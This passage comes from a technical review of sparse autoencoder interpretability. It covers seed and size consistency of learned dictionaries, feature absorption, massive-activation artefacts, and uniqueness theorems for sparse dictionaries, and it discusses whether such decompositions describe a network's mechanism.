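Paulo and Belrose added a condition that uses both of a latent's directions, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. They ran the one-to-one matching separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

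### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose found that, by this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on one layer of a small Pythia model, shared 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Pairs of latents tended to be either close counterparts or nearly unrelated, so the low figures probably aren't explained by pairs that narrowly failed to count as shared. The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

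Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model was right about 87 percent of the time when judging which passages activated the latent. Yet the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of just 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some features that a person would recognise.

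Later studies report more agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistent dictionaries are achievable and that the field should routinely measure consistency. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared seeds on ten language models. All figures below are for TopK SAEs.

| Study | Model and size of dictionary | What the figure measures | Agreement |
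|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Latents with the same partner in both matchings | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,000 latents | The same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 16,000 latents | Average cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,000 latents | Average share of other runs in which a latent reappears | 75% |
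| Delisle and Tan | Ten models, 2,000 to 33,000 latents | Latents with a close enough nearest neighbour | 47–66% |

These rows are hard to compare. An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 percent of latents are shared. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose, compared only decoder directions, used activations from a different part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow and as more latents are active at once, and rises with longer training.

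Some disagreement is a sign of unfinished training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when computing power is limited, the reconstruction error can seem to have stopped falling while the dictionaries' directions are barely more alike than those of random dictionaries. More training doesn't remove all of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs for up to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8 percent.

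Two dictionaries can also disagree even when neither has missed a feature. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. The latents that best matched the known features had an average cosine of 0.95 with them, but the dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

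### ReLU, TopK and agreement by construction

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs, which penalise the sum of the latents' activations, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that dead latents, which never become active, explain part of the conflict. This is plausible because dead latents get almost no training signal, so training does little to bring them to the same place in different runs. Song and colleagues noticed that their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average agreement.

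Later evidence supports Paulo and Belrose. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with just over 60 active latents, 81 percent of the ReLU latents reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52 percent of the TopK latents. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations, 83 percent compared with 89 percent for TopK, and nothing about the network determines whether repeatability or explained variance should matter more.

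High agreement can also be an artefact of starting every run from the same point. Archetypal SAEs, proposed in 2025 to reduce instability, build each dictionary direction as a weighted average of representative data points. Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run in the original experiments started from the same dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. When they gave each run its own random start, the archetypal dictionaries were about twice as far apart after 50 million tokens as ordinary TopK dictionaries (an average cosine distance of about 0.35, against 0.17). Paulo and Belrose note that Google DeepMind's widely used Gemma Scope SAEs also all started from one seed.

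If runs start in different places and still converge, we learn something about the trained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, though automatically written descriptions of the remaining ones could still score well. But convergence doesn't show that the network uses the latents. Two runs that both learn one latent for "red square" instead of separate latents for "red" and "square" will agree perfectly, whatever the next layer does.

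### Changing the size of the dictionary

Larger dictionaries divide features more finely, which is known as feature splitting. In 2023, a team at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text. A larger SAE had three latents instead, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for stretches that encoded ordinary characters. Researchers could still hope that a large enough dictionary would find the true features, and that smaller dictionaries gave a coarser view of the same list.

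Leask and colleagues tested this hope with two methods. The first, stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. They call a latent novel if adding it lowers the reconstruction error, because it then supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represents that information and the sum now includes it twice. In that case they remove the corresponding latents from the smaller SAE to complete a swap. Since they couldn't try every combination, they treated a GPT-2 latent as novel when its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

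Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents and found 657 latents in the larger one with no counterpart in the smaller. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary leaves some things out altogether, so it isn't just a coarser version of the larger one. By adding each larger dictionary's novel latents and replacing existing latents with its other ones, they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, and the reconstruction improved on average at each stage.

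Their second method tests whether a large dictionary's latents are atomic. It uses a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It represented each decoder direction with about four meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

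To check whether such decompositions made sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions, so the meta-latents miss much of what distinguishes these latents. The Einstein direction is also only roughly a sum of other directions, and this doesn't show that the network ever handles Germany and science separately when it processes Einstein's name.

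Splitting is fairly harmless if we can recombine the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse case. In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell it. A latent for the word "short" itself was active instead.

The "short" latent's direction had a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth the size of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it made the model much worse at naming the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues took out its "starts with S" component first, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The specific latent had absorbed the general feature, and they found absorption in every SAE they tested.

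The cause is the same preference for fewer active latents that favoured "red square". Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the SAE can represent both facts with one active latent instead of two. In a toy experiment with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE learned one latent for the combination and another that was active only when the general feature occurred *without* the specific one.

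Absorption probably isn't the main reason that dictionaries trained from different seeds disagree. As Paulo and Belrose note, absorption gets worse with longer training and fewer active latents, but both make dictionaries agree more.

### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues asked what distinguishes the latents that reappear from those that don't. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

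The importance of stable and unstable latents was compared by setting random groups of each to zero, with four unstable latents for every stable one. The average unstable latent is active on 0.18 percent of tokens and the average stable one on 0.44 percent, so the four-to-one ratio more than makes up for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

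Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. Automatically written descriptions used the word "substring" for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones. One unstable latent, for example, detects "Tor" at the start of words. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, such as "so as to".

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents, taken together, cover much the same part of the activation space in every run, which suggests that they aren't just noise. The leading directions of the subspace they span in one SAE also account for most of the variation among the unstable latents of another. These subspaces are large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so some overlap would occur by chance. For better evidence, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable latents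 from their directions alone. It worked almost as well on the other SAEs, so the unstable latents occupy a recognisable region.

Gerasimov and colleagues use an artificial example to show how this could happen. Their data had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 all lying in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs largely agreed on the plane. Many different small sets of directions can rebuild any point in a plane, so the data fix the plane much more firmly than any axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

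SAEs can also decompose curved representations in more than one way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can represent a curved surface of activations with a small group of latents that together span it, or with many latents that each cover one patch. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, two SAEs could cover the circle with patches that begin and end at different points. Their latents might not match, even though neither SAE would misdescribe the circle.

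Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from many runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was far more stable. During training, some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions do help with reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) also raised agreement, by tying each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction, and this improved reconstruction as well.

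### The most important latents

Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents in several models were less stable than the dictionary as a whole, the opposite of what we would expect if stable latents carry most of the signal. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models, only 5 to 11 percent of the top 50 reappeared under another seed, compared with 47 to 63 percent of the whole dictionary.

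They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few entries at a few positions in the text. These values help control attention and depend little on what the text says. They are so large that between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations studied lies along a single direction, the first principal component.

An SAE can reconstruct a signal along one direction in many ways. Suppose the dominant direction is the first of three axes and the activation is (1,0,0). A single latent along that axis can reconstruct it exactly, but so can a pair of latents that contribute (½,2,0) and (½,−2,0), because their second entries cancel. Another run might use (½,0,2) and (½,0,−2). Each latent in one pair has a cosine of only about 0.06 with each latent in the other, so none of them match, even though both reconstructions are perfect.

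This also explains why such latents look important.

| Contributions removed from the first pair | What remains | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1,0,0) | 0 |
| One | (½,2,0) or (½,−2,0) | 4.25 |
| Both | (0,0,0) | 1 |

Removing one latent does more harm than removing both, because nothing cancels the one that remains. The large effect comes from how the SAE divided up the signal, and does not show that the network has an important variable there.

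Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real dictionaries. About 1 percent of the active latents were partly aligned with the dominant direction, and at most 2.6 percent of these reappeared under another seed. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent's contribution perpendicular to the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole contribution.

TopK permits these arrangements because it limits how many latents are active but not how active they are. In the example, if directions have length one, the cancelling pair needs activations totalling about 4.1 and the aligned latent needs only 1, so a penalty on total activation favours the aligned latent. Adding this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1 percent. This explanation is incomplete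 because, although the same top latents now appeared in each run, most were still only partly aligned with the dominant direction.

A second remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the models where the top latents had been less reproducible than the rest, this raised the share of top-50 latents that seeds had in common from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so massive activations explain why the top of the ranking was unstable but not why dictionaries from different seeds differ in general.

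The effect did not appear in two Gemma models, where 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 latents were already shared. It also depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activation with other values it normally takes when active, instead of zero, 83 percent of GPT-2's top 50 latents were shared without any remedy. In a larger Pythia model, the figure was still only 27.5 percent.

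These results are compatible with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who removed random samples of latents rather than the top-ranked ones. Delisle and Tan also found that more important latents are slightly more reproducible across the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues rescaled the activations before training, which may have weakened the dominant direction too.

The same dominant direction distorts the usual test of faithfulness. The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance in the activations, but only 67 percent of the variance outside that direction. Two such dictionaries could both pass a very strict reconstruction test while failing to explain different parts of the variance outside it.

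### Which disagreements concern the network

A dictionary by itself is only a list of directions and implies nothing about the effects of interventions. Two dictionaries can be rival explanations only if we interpret their latents as variables the network uses.

Feature splitting rarely produces conflicting decompositions. In the larger dictionary, three latents replace the base64 latent. Merging them recovers it at least roughly, so the larger dictionary describes the same thing in more detail. The smaller dictionary also lacks the "make sure" latent, but this conflicts with the larger dictionary only if someone presents the smaller one as a complete list.

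The cancelling latents are artefacts of training. Which ones appear depends on the seed, and a small change to the SAE's objective makes the choice repeatable without changing the network. Much of the disagreement within a shared subspace may be similar, in which case the finding is the subspace, and the choice of axes within it is a convention. This assumes that later layers don't depend on particular directions within the subspace. If they do, two sets of axes give different predictions about what happens when we change one coordinate and hold the others fixed, and at most one set can be right.

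Absorption does lead to a false claim about the network. If the first Gemma latent were the model's only variable for "starts with S", the model would not register the first letter of "short", but Chanin and colleagues' experiments show that it does. A dictionary with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" would give the right prediction. The choice between "Einstein" and its supposed parts could be a real dispute of the same kind, but the meta-SAE can't settle it because it doesn't test what the network does with the direction.

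Nobody has sorted the unmatched latents of a large model into these groups. Even after Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, between a third and just over half of all latents had no match in a dictionary trained with another seed, and we don't know how many of those reflect a real difference in the computation the dictionaries describe.

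## When a sparse dictionary is unique

If two training runs give different dictionaries, either many dictionaries fit the activations equally well or only one does and at least one run failed to find it. Long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, mathematicians working on signal processing found conditions under which only one sparse dictionary can reproduce a set of data exactly. If a network's activations met those conditions, they would have one correct list of directions, and disagreements between SAEs would be training errors.

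### One dictionary, several codes

Suppose first that we know the dictionary D. A code for an activation x is a list of weights z with Dz = x, and it is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. When D has more columns than rows, infinitely many codes give the same x, so we need sparsity to single one out.

If two k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. When every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, this equation has no solution except zero, so z = z′. The spark of D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, so we can write the condition as

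spark(D) > 2k.

The coloured shapes show how it can fail. The directions "red" = (1,0), "square" = (0,1) and "red square" = (1,1)/√2 lie in a plane. No two of them are parallel, but the three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. That is enough for codes with one active latent but not for codes with two. The activation (2,1), for example, has two codes:

(2,1) = 2 × "red" + 1 × "square"

(2,1) = 1 × "red" + √2 × "red square"

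Each uses two latents, so we can't choose between them by counting.

With more dimensions, a dictionary can usually have more active latents and still give unique codes. Any d + 1 directions in d dimensions are dependent, but d directions picked at random almost never are, so a random dictionary in 768 dimensions has unique codes with up to 384 active latents. But if the direction for "red square" is exactly a weighted sum of those for "red" and "square", the spark is at most 3 in any number of dimensions.

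Spark is also impractical to compute for a large dictionary, and it counts columns as independent even if they are very nearly dependent. That matters for SAEs, whose reconstructions are only approximate. A stricter condition is the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖² for every 2k-sparse v.

Uniqueness depends on the lower bound ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖. If two k-sparse codes each rebuild x to within an error ε, they differ by at most 2ε/γ. When γ is tiny, very different codes can both rebuild x to within ε.

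Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate how many dimensions are needed to recover a sparse code. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, and ignoring constant factors, about 920 dimensions are enough for a non-linear method, but a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000, so its activations could have unique codes that no linear method can recover.

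### Recovering the dictionary itself

In practice we don't know D either. Without assuming that the codes are sparse, we couldn't recover it from any amount of data, because replacing D with DM and z with M⁻¹z, for any invertible matrix M, leaves every activation unchanged. But most such changes make the codes less sparse, so requiring sparsity can be enough to determine the dictionary.

Suppose two features are active at a time and their strengths vary freely. Inputs with features a and b span one plane, and inputs with a and c span another. If the directions satisfy the spark condition, these planes meet only in the line along a's direction. Any other dictionary of the same size that represents these inputs with two active directions at a time must produce the same planes, so it must contain a direction along each line where two of them meet.

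Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that for m directions and k-sparse codes, there is a set of k·C(m,k)² codes from which any dictionary that meets the spark condition can be recovered up to order and scaling. Here C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from m. With 4,096 directions and 40 active at once, the set contains more than 10¹⁹⁰ codes. Hillar and Sommer add that a large enough random sample typically works too, but real text isn't a random sample of feature combinations. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) derives the classic spark result from a more general theory.

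Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs. If an encoder can recover every k-sparse code from its reconstruction, then two codes with the same reconstruction must be equal, so the dictionary meets the spark condition. Training encourages this recovery only on the activations the SAE sees. In a favourable artificial case, with 16 features in eight dimensions and three active at a time, TopK SAEs learned directions close to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

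An SAE can return the wrong feature strengths even when it has the right directions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, a simplified SAE with exactly these directions returns 0.3, 0 and 0. They prove that such an SAE recovers the features fully when they are so sparse that two are almost never active together, but researchers usually allow dozens of latents to be active at once.

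Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the learned directions are often the bigger problem. In artificial data, they tested combinations of features that hadn't occurred together in training. A method that searches for the best code separately for each input recovered the features almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but not with the dictionary an SAE had learned, because many of the SAE's directions were badly wrong. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) designed a training method that provably finds every feature if the data follow the statistical model they assume.

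### The atomic theory

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, but nobody knows the right size or sparsity for a language model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend the comparison to dictionaries that differ in both. They begin with a postulate about the activation f(x) that a network produces for an input x:

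f(x) = Az(x) for every x.

The matrix A has M columns of length one, called atomic directions. The list z(x) gives the strengths of the atomic features, with none negative and at most K nonzero. Two further assumptions are that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2K-sparse v, and that z is "rich", meaning that for every set of K atomic features, the strengths found on inputs that use only those features don't fit into any finite union of lower-dimensional subspaces.

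The coloured shapes aren't rich because redness and squareness are each either 0 or 1. The three nonzero activations therefore lie on three lines, and a dictionary with one direction per line can describe every object with a single active latent. If both properties varied independently in strength, the activations would spread over an area that no finite number of lines could cover, and a "red square" latent could no longer replace the "red" and "square" latents.

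Now take any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly, with m directions, at most k of them active, and the same kind of lower bound. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if at least one of these holds:

- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

They prove that an efficient dictionary must be A, apart from the order of its columns. A has M directions, of which up to K are active at once, so any exact dictionary must sometimes use at least K active directions, and one with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K. They checked the theoretical results in Lean, a proof-checking language.

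The proof first uses richness. Any set of K atoms spans a K-dimensional space, which a rival dictionary must cover using finitely many sets of k directions. Finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover a larger one, so a single set of k rival directions must span the whole space, which requires k to be at least K. If k equals K and the dictionaries are the same size, the spaces coincide and their intersections give the atoms, as with the planes above. For a smaller rival dictionary, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival directions needed to build it. They show that if k were below 2K, every atom could be paired with a different rival direction, which is impossible when there are fewer directions than atoms.

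For almost all choices of atomic directions, a smaller dictionary needs even more directions active at once. In d dimensions, an exact dictionary with a fraction q fewer directions needs at least 1 + q(d − 1) of them active at once. With 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with a tenth fewer directions would need more than 300 active.

None of this is evidence that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that, given how much SAEs vary, one could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate. The richness condition is also very hard to satisfy, because every combination of K atoms has to occur in infinitely many proportions, including combinations that no sensible text contains. Even if it holds, the theorem doesn't rule out exact dictionaries that are larger than A and no sparser.

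### Common atoms first

A real SAE only approximates the activations and may have far fewer latents than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle covers this case. They assume that exactly K atoms are active on each input, that their strengths vary smoothly, and that no atom is almost always accompanied by another. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these probabilities for all atoms rarer than the m-th most common. An SAE with m latents, the correct sparsity and a nearly optimal error then recovers every atom for which

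pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that depends on how accurate the recovery must be.

A dictionary of the m most common atoms makes errors only when a rarer atom appears, so the best possible error is at most proportional to T(m). A dictionary that missed an atom whose frequency is much higher than T(m) would do worse. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the best dictionary must include more of the atoms. Two SAEs of different sizes can therefore differ in many latents and still share the common atoms.

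The guarantee is weak. If the probability of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows like m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the size of the dictionary. With α = 2, a dictionary 32 times larger has fewer than six times as many guaranteed atoms. Word frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, which makes the exponent close to zero. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of atoms in simulations, so the bound may understate how many can be recovered.

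They tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. The SAEs had from 512 to 131,072 latents. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of the Gemini directions and 69 percent of the Nemotron directions had a match in every larger dictionary, at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7.

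They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Each pair of collections shared between 26 and 59 percent of the SAE directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Pairs typically shared about 1 percent of those directions, and at most 15 percent. Some pairs had texts in common because one collection was the full set from which the other four came, but the same overlap applied to the principal components.

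These results are good evidence against the view that larger SAEs just replace every feature with narrower ones, but weaker evidence for atoms. The theory predicts that many directions will match, but not how many, and common patterns in the texts might produce stable directions even if no exact sparse dictionary existed. A cosine of 0.7 also can't distinguish an atom from a mixture dominated by that atom. An embedding is a model's final output, so no later layers use it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the activations inside language models next.

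### Parents and children

Many features are nested. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" feature is active only when the "dog" feature is. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to such pairs, because richness requires each atom to appear without the other. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a separate version of the recovery principle for them, based on an identity. If child j is active only when parent i is, then

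zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

Expanding the right-hand side adds λzⱼaᵢ and then subtracts it. For any λ, we can therefore add λ times the child's strength to the parent's strength and subtract λ times the parent's direction from the child's direction. Suppose the direction for "dog" is (1,0), the direction for "labrador" is (0,1), and a text about a labrador activates both with strength 1, giving the activation (1,1).

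| λ | Strength of "dog" | Direction of "labrador" | What remains after ablating "labrador" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| 1 | 2 | (−1,1) | (2,0) |
| −1 | 0 | (1,1) | (0,0) |

Peng and colleagues allow children to be stronger than their parents, so a negative λ would sometimes give the parent a negative strength, which their dictionaries don't allow. λ must therefore be at least zero. Every such λ leaves each latent active on exactly the same inputs as before, so their version of the principle guarantees only that we recover *when* parents and children are active. It doesn't determine how strongly the parent is active or which way the child points, and the effect of ablating the child depends on both, as the last column shows. The "labrador" directions for λ = 0 and λ = 1 have a cosine of 0.707. If the larger λ were slightly above 1, the two directions would count as different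 features in a comparison of seeds, even though they respond to the same texts.

If children are never stronger than their parents, λ = −1 is also possible. The "dog" latent then switches off for labradors and the "labrador" latent carries both features, which is called absorption. The identity alone doesn't rule this out.

Peng and colleagues found parent features that vanished and came back as the dictionary grew. For one family of features, they picked the latent that best detected an initial "a" in each of several SAEs of different sizes. The table shows how often each chosen latent was active for four longer prefixes.

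| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain this with "molecules", learned directions that mix several atoms. A small SAE has room for only one molecule to cover the whole family. A medium one does better with separate molecules that each combine the parent with one child, so no single direction detects the family as a whole. A large one has room for separate directions for the parent and each child.

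The parent seems to have vanished mostly because the sparsity limit was too tight to keep it active alongside its children, rather than because of the SAE's size. Their larger SAEs also had more active latents, 128 in the largest compared with 32 in the smallest. When they allowed the small SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another is, unless the two have the same direction. The penalty favours a single "labrador" latent along (1,1) for the same reason that it favoured "red square". Making the dictionary wider doesn't restore the parent latent. By the same reasoning, an optimal dictionary can keep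 splitting latents until every distinct direction in the data has its own.

The two results are compatible because they concern different objectives. Peng and colleagues limit how many latents are active but not their total activation, and they consider only dictionaries that satisfy the isometry bound, which ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce. The experiments fit this explanation. Dorrell examined about 3,700 latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no pair that broke his condition on text like the SAE's training data, though some pairs broke it on code and on French and German text. Peng and colleagues found more than 114,000 parent–child pairs in their largest Gemini SAE, including "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". This isn't a controlled comparison because the networks differ, but it suggests whether "dog" appears in the list depends heavily on the sparsity rule a researcher picks.

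### SAEs designed to be identifiable

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to build the conditions for uniqueness into SAEs. They point out that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee unique activations. They prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on a substantial set of inputs. With the three directions in the plane, two SAEs could learn the same directions, but only one of them might activate the "square" latent on (2,1).

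Checking the isometry property for every combination of latents isn't feasible, so a weaker condition requires it only for combinations that come from pairs of real inputs. If two SAEs satisfy this condition and reconstruct accurately, and the data is varied enough, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, with the difference shrinking to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, differs from a TopK SAE in two ways. It allows negative weights, so it doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions, and its training penalises sets of latents that are too close to being dependent. A second version also has an encoder that refines the code over five steps. The table compares SAEs trained with different seeds, first on artificial data with 4,096 random directions and then on a small Pythia model. "Overlap" is the number of latents active in both SAEs on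 an input, divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Artificial data: cosine | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| TopK with negative weights | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The five-step encoder almost completely solved the artificial problem. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error but gave the least stable results. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of training the encoder. The researchers also built the artificial activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, and Pythia's activations may not have that form, which could explain the instability instead.

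Uniqueness theorems usually leave only the order of the latents undetermined. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) fix that order by repeatedly dropping all latents after a random point in the list during training, so the early ones have to reconstruct as much as they can by themselves. They prove that if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the codes are non-negative, the best solution recovers the features in order of how often they occur. The order itself doesn't matter, but fixing it also seems to help training find the right directions. On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAE's early latents were more stable across seeds than those of the comparison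 SAEs, but its average stability over the whole dictionary was lower.

Two SAEs that seem to suggest different mechanisms may both be correct, because one dictionary may describe the same mechanism in more detail than the other. I therefore disagree with Nelson and colleagues, who call stability a "bare minimum" and argue that two such SAEs can't both be correct. Stability also isn't sufficient to identify a network's computation, because two networks that share a layer also share its dictionary, even if their later layers use the features differently.

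## Whether a decomposition describes the data, the activations or the mechanism

A computation consists of states and of rules that lead from one state to the next. Putnam's groupings of a rock's physical states supplied the states but not the rules, which is why Chalmers required more. A sparse dictionary is far less arbitrary than Putnam's groupings, but it also describes only the states. For example, it can reconstruct the activation for a red square as 1 × "red" plus 1 × "square" without specifying what the next layer does with these features.

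We can't recover the rules by passing each latent through the next layer separately and adding up the results, because that works for weighted sums but not for the ReLU that follows them. If the next neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), "red" and "square" each give 0 alone but give 1 together. This neuron computes only the conjunction, which is not in the dictionary of "red" and "square", even though that dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly.

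Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that this is tolerable in a description of what activations contain. Features are then only a basis, and a poor one makes the computation hard to follow but doesn't mislead anyone. But researchers often claim more. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from correlations through interventions to counterfactuals about individual cases. They say that good reconstruction belongs on the lowest rung and that the claim that an SAE has found a unique set of concepts belongs on the highest.

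### Dictionaries for random networks

An accurate description of activations may still reflect little of what the network learned. Text is sparse before any network processes it, because most words are absent from most sentences. If a network only gave each word its own random vector, a sparse dictionary would fit those vectors well.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They had a language model describe a sample of latents from both. The language model then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent.

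In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Measures of reconstruction were often similar too. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave the trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. A random network's latents therefore seem to be interpretable largely because each word always has the same vector. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the text or may add to it, but they don't decide between the two.

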